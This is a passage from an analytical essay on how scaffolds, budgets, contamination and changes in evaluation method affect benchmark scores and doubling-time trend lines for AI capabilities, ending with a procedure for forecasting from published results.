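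Neither column uses a fully constant protocol. According to SWE-bench, results from releases 1.x and 2.x of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable, because 1.x extracts the command from the model's text while 2.x has the model make a formal tool call. Release 1.x also sets the temperature to zero where a model allows it, while 2.x leaves it unset. The two oldest scores probably come from 1.x and the rest from 2.x, which could explain some of the extra steepness. Anthropic's method also changed. Keenable notes that the Opus 4.6 score is an average over 25 trials with a modified prompt.

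Two evaluators can also get different scores with the same scaffold. Vals AI reports 70.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.8 points below the SWE-bench leaderboard, but 78.2% for Opus 4.6, 2.6 points above it. The two leaderboards also rank Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in opposite orders. Vals AI reports 69.0% for GPT-5, while SWE-bench (2025) found it level with Claude Sonnet 4, which scored about 65%. A gap of three or four points would matter little over several years, but it is a sizeable part of the seven-point difference between the two rises in the table.

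In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) found a similar pattern with a different scaffold. CAIS ran models going back to GPT-4o in Terminus-2, which gives a model only a command line. OpenAI's models consistently scored higher in Codex, but the gap shrank from 25% for GPT-5 to 4% for GPT-5.4. If these are percentage points, as the GPT-5.4 scores suggest, the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 was about 21 points larger in Terminus-2 than in Codex.

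For Anthropic's models, the two methods mostly give similar scores. Opus 4.5 scored 51.4% in Terminus-2 and 51.6% in Anthropic's own test. Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2 and 53.4% in Anthropic's test. The same-scaffold series again rises faster, by 5.3 points instead of 1.8, but sampling error could explain a difference this small.

By 2026, models sometimes scored higher in the bare scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, than in the developers' own products. Vals AI lists GPT-5.5 at 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex, and Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code. But the runs in the products were much shorter. GPT-5.5 averaged under two minutes per task in Codex and about seven in mini-SWE-agent, where it cost roughly twice as much. The scores may therefore depend more on how long the models worked than on the quality of the scaffolds.

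### The slope depends on which scaffold is held constant

On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, two newer models scored no higher than an older one when all three ran in the same scaffold, SWE-agent, on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports 54% for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, at high reasoning effort. GPT-5, also from August, scored 46% at medium effort. With only 50 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 7 points, so real progress could easily have gone undetected. In the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold, GPT-5 scored 12%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 24% at high effort.

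Larger tests also show how much the choice of scaffold matters. *Beyond Outcomes* (2026) lists results for the same three models in three coding scaffolds.

| Model | Agentless | OpenHands | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 36.2% | 25.6% | 18.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 42.4% | 39.0% | 24.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.6% | 52.2% | 45.8% |
| Rise from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.4 points | 26.6 points | 27.0 points |

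Each column keeps the scaffold constant, but the measured gain is three times as large with OpenHands and SWE-agent as with Agentless. Agentless has the model find the faulty code, write a fix and check it, always in that order. OpenHands and SWE-agent let the model choose each next step. GPT-4o was bad at choosing, so it did best with the fixed sequence in Agentless. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much better at working as an agent, but it could make little use of that skill in Agentless.

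If each model uses whichever of the three scaffolds works best for it, the rise is 16 points, from 36.2% to 52.2%. This is arguably the fairest available comparison, because all three scaffolds existed when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out and no model is tested in one that suits it badly. The result still depends on which scaffolds were included.

Scaffold choice can also affect comparisons between current models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that GLM-5.3's score varies by only 0.9 points between scaffolds, while the score of Inkling, the weakest of the three models tested in several scaffolds, varies by 7.5. GLM-5.3 leads Inkling by 12.5 points with the Pi scaffold and by 4.8 with OpenCode. Inkling solved 21 of the 51 hardest tasks with Pi and 32 with OpenCode.

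### What can go wrong in a retest

Once a developer withdraws a closed model, nobody outside the company can run it on new tasks or in a new scaffold. METR could include the March 2023 GPT-4 and o1-preview in TH1.1 only because it had run both on the new tasks before they were withdrawn. Evaluators who plan to change their protocol therefore need to test old closed models while they are still available. Models with openly published weights can still be tested later.

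Evaluators can measure the effect of some changes from stored results, without running the models again. They can cut old transcripts short to see how a model would have scored with a smaller budget, or fit a new curve to old successes and failures. In March 2026, METR corrected a penalty term in its curve fitting that had made every success curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. In a series spanning six doublings, if the newest model's horizon falls by 20% and the oldest model's stays the same, an 89-day doubling time becomes about 94 days. This increase is about half the size of the 11-day change in doubling time that the new software made between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5.

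Short context windows are another obstacle. The version of GPT-4 in METR's retest could hold about 32,000 tokens. The scaffold that McFadyen and colleagues used at AISI summarises the conversation only when it passes 130,000 tokens, so this GPT-4's context window would fill up long before the first summary. SWE-rebench, a coding leaderboard that uses one scaffold for every model, sets the context to 128,000 tokens unless a model supports less. Older models can therefore be included, but with less of the history available to them. Whether this is unfair depends on the question the test is meant to answer, since a short context is a real limitation of the model.

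An older model may also have had no training with the tools it is given. In *Beyond Outcomes*, DeepSeek R1 solved 2.0% of the problems in SWE-agent and DeepSeek V3 solved 4.2%. These low scores probably reflect trouble with the scaffold more than weak programming, since R1-0528, a later version of R1, did well in Agentless. Plotting R1 at 2% would make almost any later model look like a huge advance.

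Test questions that became public after an older model was trained cause the opposite problem, because they can give the newer model an unfair advantage. *ORACLE-SWE* (2026), a study of what information coding agents need, tested GPT-4o alongside GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified partly because GPT-4o shows less contamination there. This difference in contamination makes the trend too steep, even if both models run in the same scaffold and the rest of the protocol is identical.

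The most recent scores on SWE-bench Verified are hard to interpret because some models may remember the fixes. Using mini-SWE-agent, Vals AI measured 69.0% for GPT-5 and 97.0% for Claude Opus 5, which was released about a year later. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the problems contain errors, such as an ambiguous description or a test that rejects a valid fix. A model can sometimes pass a faulty problem by luck, but a score of 97% suggests that memorization may have helped, which would fit the contamination that OpenAI reported.

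METR keeps most of its tasks private, which should reduce the risk that models in a retest have trained on them. About 15% are public, and for most models, leaving those out changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10%. The exception is Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon falls by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. The difference comes almost entirely from a few tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems where the goal is to optimise something. Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation in general, so METR's analyst suspects that a handful of tasks have a large effect on this one model's result. This seems plausible, but it means that a comparison of Opus 4.6 with an older model depends heavily on whether those tasks are included.

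### How much were older models under-elicited?

The retests give little evidence that older models would have performed much better with newer standard software. On the original tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was about a third shorter in Inspect, the newer software, than in Vivaria, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was almost the same in both. In the coding comparisons, a bare command-line scaffold usually lowered older models' scores more than newer models' scores.

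But a scaffold that suited an older model could raise its score substantially. GPT-4o scored 11 to 17 points higher with Agentless than with the two scaffolds that let it choose its own steps. Greenblatt's program search on ARC-AGI-1 gave GPT-4o an even larger gain, though it used far more computation and a method designed for the puzzles.

In a routine retest, the evaluator applies a protocol developed for current models to an old model, without looking for gains like these. The result fills in one more cell of the two-by-two comparison of models and methods, but finding out how good the old model could be would take new elicitation work. METR left GPT-3.5 out of TH1.1 because including it would have required substantial changes to the scaffold, so GPT-3.5's published horizon still comes from the original tests.

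## Which testing method should a trend line for forecasting use?

Even if evaluators could retest every old model, forecasters would still have to decide what to hold constant. They could use one fixed protocol for all models, or the best elicitation available at each date. They could also give every model the same budget per task, or a budget equal to a fixed share of what a person would charge for the task. These methods measure different things and can give very different doubling times.

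The table below uses an invented example. An old model has a time horizon of 1 hour with a basic scaffold and 2 million tokens per task, which cost $2. Nobody at the time knows how to make it perform better. A new model comes out a year later, when tokens cost half as much. A person would charge $100 an hour to do the tasks.

| Rule | What the new model gets | Its horizon | Doubling time | Question the trend answers |
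|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed protocol | Basic scaffold, 2 million tokens | 4 hours | 6 months | How fast is model ability growing? |
| Equal money per task | Basic scaffold, $2 | 5 hours | 5.2 months | What can a given budget buy? |
| Equal share of human cost | Basic scaffold, $2 per hour of human work | 8 hours | 4 months | When is AI cheap enough to use widely? |
| Best elicitation at each date | New scaffold, $100 | 16 hours | 3 months | When does a capability first exist at any price? |

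A fixed protocol works best when it doesn't hold any model back. Short exam questions come close to this. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, the prompt typically matters little for modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond. But three older open-weight models scored 13–15% in Epoch AI's runs of that benchmark, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they often didn't write the answer in the required format. A trend line that starts from such scores is too steep. A fixed protocol can also hold back newer models, as the Standard harness does on ARC-AGI-3 by discarding their reasoning.

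Using the best elicitation available at each date suits questions about danger. A government worried about AI cyberattacks should care about what the most determined attacker can get from a model, not what an average user gets. But a trend built this way partly measures how hard people have tried to raise scores, and picking the best of several noisy scores adds an upward bias. If six scores for the same model vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest will be about 2.5 points too high on average. Newer models often have more settings to choose from, so this bias can steepen the trend. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids the problem by treating each reasoning-effort setting as a separate test-taker.

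Giving each model the same amount of money per task works best when the tasks are of similar size. The necessary data are becoming easier to find. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests and compares language models, now reports the average cost, time and output tokens per task for every model in its index. But the forecaster must choose whether to use an old model's launch price or its current price. Like any spending cap, this method also makes the trend depend on sellers' profit margins, and it restricts long tasks much more than short ones.

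Greenblatt's proposal, to compare results at an equal share of human cost, solves this last problem because the budget grows with the task. It is the best rule for long tasks, but it needs reliable human times. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times from people who did them, and the rest had estimates. METR also thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert would take, because the people it hires know less about the task than someone who does similar work every day. This would make AI look cheaper relative to human work than it is.

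The price of a single run also leaves out the cost of failed runs, including the time someone spends identifying them. METR points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is above 98%. A cheap model with a long 50% horizon may be of little use for those tasks.

### What the main trackers do

The table shows the practices of five trackers as of autumn 2026. (A dash means unknown.)

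| Tracker | Scaffold | Attempts | Reasoning setting | Budget | Older models rerun? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, time horizons | Chosen for each model on practice tasks | 6 runs per task | – | Token and time limits, which can differ by model | 14 of 33 in January 2026 |
| Epoch AI, own tests | Same settings for all models | 8 or 16 runs on exam questions, averaged | Several; the index keeps the best score | 1 million tokens per question on FrontierMath Tier 4 | "Key models" after the 2026 SWE-bench upgrade |
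| ARC Prize | None for ARC-AGI-1 and 2; two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 | One run | Several levels | $10,000 per run | No rule in its testing policy |
| AISI, cyber horizons | – | A few runs per task | – | 2.5 million tokens, later also 50 million | Models from the past year, at both budgets |
| Artificial Analysis | Same for all models on each test | First attempt, averaged over 1 to 5 repeats | Named in the entry, such as "max" | Turn limits on some agent tasks; token limits that depend on the type of model | At least some |

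METR's method is a compromise between a fixed protocol and the best elicitation. METR gives every model the same tasks but picks a scaffold to suit each one. It can also vary the budget, and it gave GPT-5 twice as many tokens as Opus 4.5. This is reasonable if both had enough, but it makes the results less useful for comparing costs. METR also warns that its published horizons are not a complete record of the most capable models. As of September, it had published none for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. A forecaster who uses METR's chart to find when a capability first appeared could therefore get a date that is too late.

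Epoch AI's index keeps each model's best score, which makes it closest to the best-elicitation rule. But Epoch AI runs only 13 of the index's 59 benchmarks itself. It takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards and 14 from developers' own reports. Other testers' choices therefore affect the index, including METR's change of scaffold for o1-preview and o1. To reduce the bias from developers who publish only their best results, Epoch AI adds scores from its own tests and independent leaderboards, which are published whether or not the model does well.

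On the hardest mathematics problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* allows at most 1 million tokens per question. In AISI's tests, FrontierMath scores kept rising well beyond that limit. Because the limit applies to every setting, taking the best score across settings doesn't remove it.

ARC Prize publishes the cost of its runs at retail prices, and it gives models no tools such as web search or code execution unless it states otherwise. Its policy caps each run at $10,000, but GPT-6 Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 results cost far more. A forecaster who wants scores at a fixed budget therefore needs to check the cost of each run instead of relying on the cap.

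Artificial Analysis comes closest to a fixed protocol, but its protocol still varies by model. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says all models are tested under identical conditions, but it limits non-reasoning models to 16,384 output tokens and lets reasoning models write as much as their makers allow. Non-reasoning models probably seldom need more than that, but the index still doesn't hold test-time compute constant once reasoning models enter it.

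The tests behind the index have also changed. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with version 4.0, which has harder tasks and different limits on time and computing resources. It switched the test's harness from Terminus-2 to mini-SWE-agent at the same time, according to The Code, a newsletter. By late November the index had reached version 5.0.1, with a new set of nine evaluations and new weights. Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, from June, on the new Terminal-Bench, so some older models have scores under the newer method. But index scores from different versions shouldn't be plotted on the same trend line.

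### How the trend looks once price is counted

None of these trackers shows directly how fast scores rise at a constant price. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated this for three benchmarks in *The Price of Progress*. They multiplied Epoch AI's counts of the tokens each model used on a benchmark by past token prices, which they recovered from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website. The data run from April 2024 to November 2025. The largest set, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models.

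For each benchmark, they fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

where price is the cost of running the whole benchmark, logit(score) is the score in log-odds and t is time. The coefficient β₂ shows how fast the price falls for a given score. In their main analysis, they dropped every model that an earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since a customer looking for good value would not choose it.

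They also ran the comparison the other way round, by fitting the score to time alone and then to time and price together:

logit(score) = α + β₃ · t + β₄ · log(price)

In this second equation, β₃ shows how fast scores rise at a constant price.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price for a given score | 90% interval | Yearly gain in log-odds | Same, at constant price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
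| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 1.10 | 0.89 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the fall in price as 5- to 10-fold a year. The SWE-bench estimate comes from only 13 data points, and its interval includes a rise in price. The price fell much faster for high scores. On GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which many competing hosts sell, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. This left a fall of about 3-fold a year.

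Over the same period, the cost of running these benchmarks on the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold because they concern different scores. Suppose last year's record run cost $100 and matching it now costs $10. If a new record takes 100 times as much computation as matching the old one, it costs $1,000, which is 10 times what last year's record cost. Together, the two ranges imply that each year's record would have cost roughly 15 to 180 times as much as the one before if prices and efficiency had stayed the same.

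On GPQA Diamond, holding price constant cuts the rate of progress roughly in half. A score of 50% would rise to 79% in a year at the full rate, but only to 66% at constant price. The effect is much smaller on the other two benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have raised scores there without directly raising the cost of each answer.

The halving doesn't appear in the models that set new records on GPQA Diamond, which are the ones a frontier trend line uses. Their scores rose by 1.00 in log-odds per year with or without the control for price. There are only seven such models, so this is weak evidence that price didn't matter, but the result for the wider sample doesn't necessarily apply to the frontier.

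The prices may also be too low for some open-weight models. Gundlach and colleagues used the lowest price that any host offered, but the scores came from Epoch's runs, which may have used a different host. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some hosts and below 40% through others. A model may therefore score lower on the cheapest host than it did in Epoch's run.

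### What the choice does to a forecast

Small differences in doubling time quickly lead to large differences in the forecast when a forecaster extends the line. Starting from a horizon of 8 hours, a 4-month doubling time gives six doublings in two years and a horizon of 512 hours, about three months of full-time work. A 6-month doubling time gives four doublings and a horizon of 128 hours, about three weeks.

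In the earlier example, a horizon rose from 1 hour to 8 in a year, doubling every 4 months. One of the three doublings came from a new scaffold, and without it the horizon would have doubled every 6 months. A forecaster who extends the 4-month trend assumes that evaluators will find another scaffold that good every year. If the scaffold was a one-off improvement, it changes the level of the line but not its slope. The forecast should then start from 8 hours, because people can keep using the new scaffold, and double every 6 months.

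The table gives the time until the horizon reaches three thresholds. The last column is for someone who keeps using the old scaffold, with which the model has a horizon of 4 hours.

| Threshold | From 8 hours, 4-month doubling | From 8 hours, 6-month doubling | From 4 hours, 6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 9 months | 14 months | 20 months |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 18 months | 26 months | 32 months |
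| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 32 months | 48 months | 54 months |

Treating the one-off gain as growth makes the trend line too steep, so the error is larger for more distant thresholds. It puts the working-month threshold about 9 months too early and the working-year threshold 16 months too early. Leaving the gain out altogether delays every threshold by 6 months. In general, a one-off gain that multiplies the horizon by m moves every date by D · log₂(m), where D is the doubling time.

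Extending the steeper line is sometimes right. If evaluators have found similar gains every year and still have room for more, those gains are part of the trend in what the best systems can do. The case for extending it is weaker when the gain came from something that can't continue for long, such as rising spending that is already close to the cost of human work.

Price can further delay the wide use of a capability after it is first demonstrated. Suppose a system can do a job, but at first costs 30 times what a person would charge. If that cost falls 5- to 10-fold a year, it reaches the human price after 1.5 to 2.1 years. At the 31-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for the highest GPQA scores, this takes only about a year. These rates all come from exam questions, so they are a rough guide at best for long agent tasks.

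### Working from published scores

Someone who has only published scores can still get a usable trend in many cases. The following procedure should catch the worst mistakes.

1. Choose the question before looking at the chart, because it determines which of the four rules to use. A forecast of wide use needs costs, for example, and a chart of record scores won't supply them.

2. For each score, look up the exact model version, who ran the test, the version of the benchmark, the scaffold and tools, the number of attempts and how the tester chose among them, the reasoning setting, the budget and the cost. Footnotes and changelogs often contain what the chart leaves out. Take all values of an index from the same edition. Epoch AI fits its index to all models at once, so an old model's value can change when new results come in.

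3. Discard any pair of scores that differ in the number of attempts, the harness or the benchmark version, unless some model has a score under both methods. That model can serve as a link, and several are better than one. Treat a developer's score and an independent one as different methods too. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%. That gap is 0.42 in log-odds, or about five months of progress at the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for record-setting models.

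4. Estimate how large the remaining protocol effect could be, using the closest case where someone has measured it, and recalculate the slope at both extremes.

5. Look at the range of slopes, not only the central one, and decide whether it is narrow enough to answer the question.

For example, suppose a model has a 1-hour horizon, its successor a year later has an 8-hour horizon, and the evaluator changed its testing software in between. When METR ran five models in both Vivaria and Inspect, the horizon in Inspect was between 0.65 and 1.34 times the horizon in Vivaria. These ratios are noisy, so they give a cautious bound for a change of this kind. If the newer model's result could be off by the same factors, the true growth was between 2.6 and 3.6 doublings, and the doubling time was between 3.3 and 4.7 months. If the same growth rate had lasted three years, the same uncertainty would put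 the doubling time between only 3.7 and 4.2 months.

A larger token budget can matter much more. GPT-5.3 Codex's cyber horizon grew by almost 1.8 doublings when the model could retry failed tasks with a larger budget. If the 8-hour result in the example included a gain of this size, the like-for-like doubling time would be nearly 10 months instead of 4. One year of data therefore gives a very unreliable estimate of the slope when there is an unexplained difference in budget.

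It is sometimes better not to fit a line at all. This applies when the testing method could plausibly explain the whole rise, when an apparent acceleration begins just as the method changes and no model was tested with both methods, or when most recent scores are close to a benchmark's ceiling. METR calls horizons above 16 hours unreliable with the task suite it introduced in January 2026. Estimates were imprecise even below 16 hours, as the very wide interval around Opus 4.5's horizon showed. METR says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, so a line through a few such models would mostly fit noise.

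A forecaster who doesn't fit a trend line can still use the individual scores. Whatever the slope of the trend, a well-documented success shows that a system could do the task on the test date at the reported cost.
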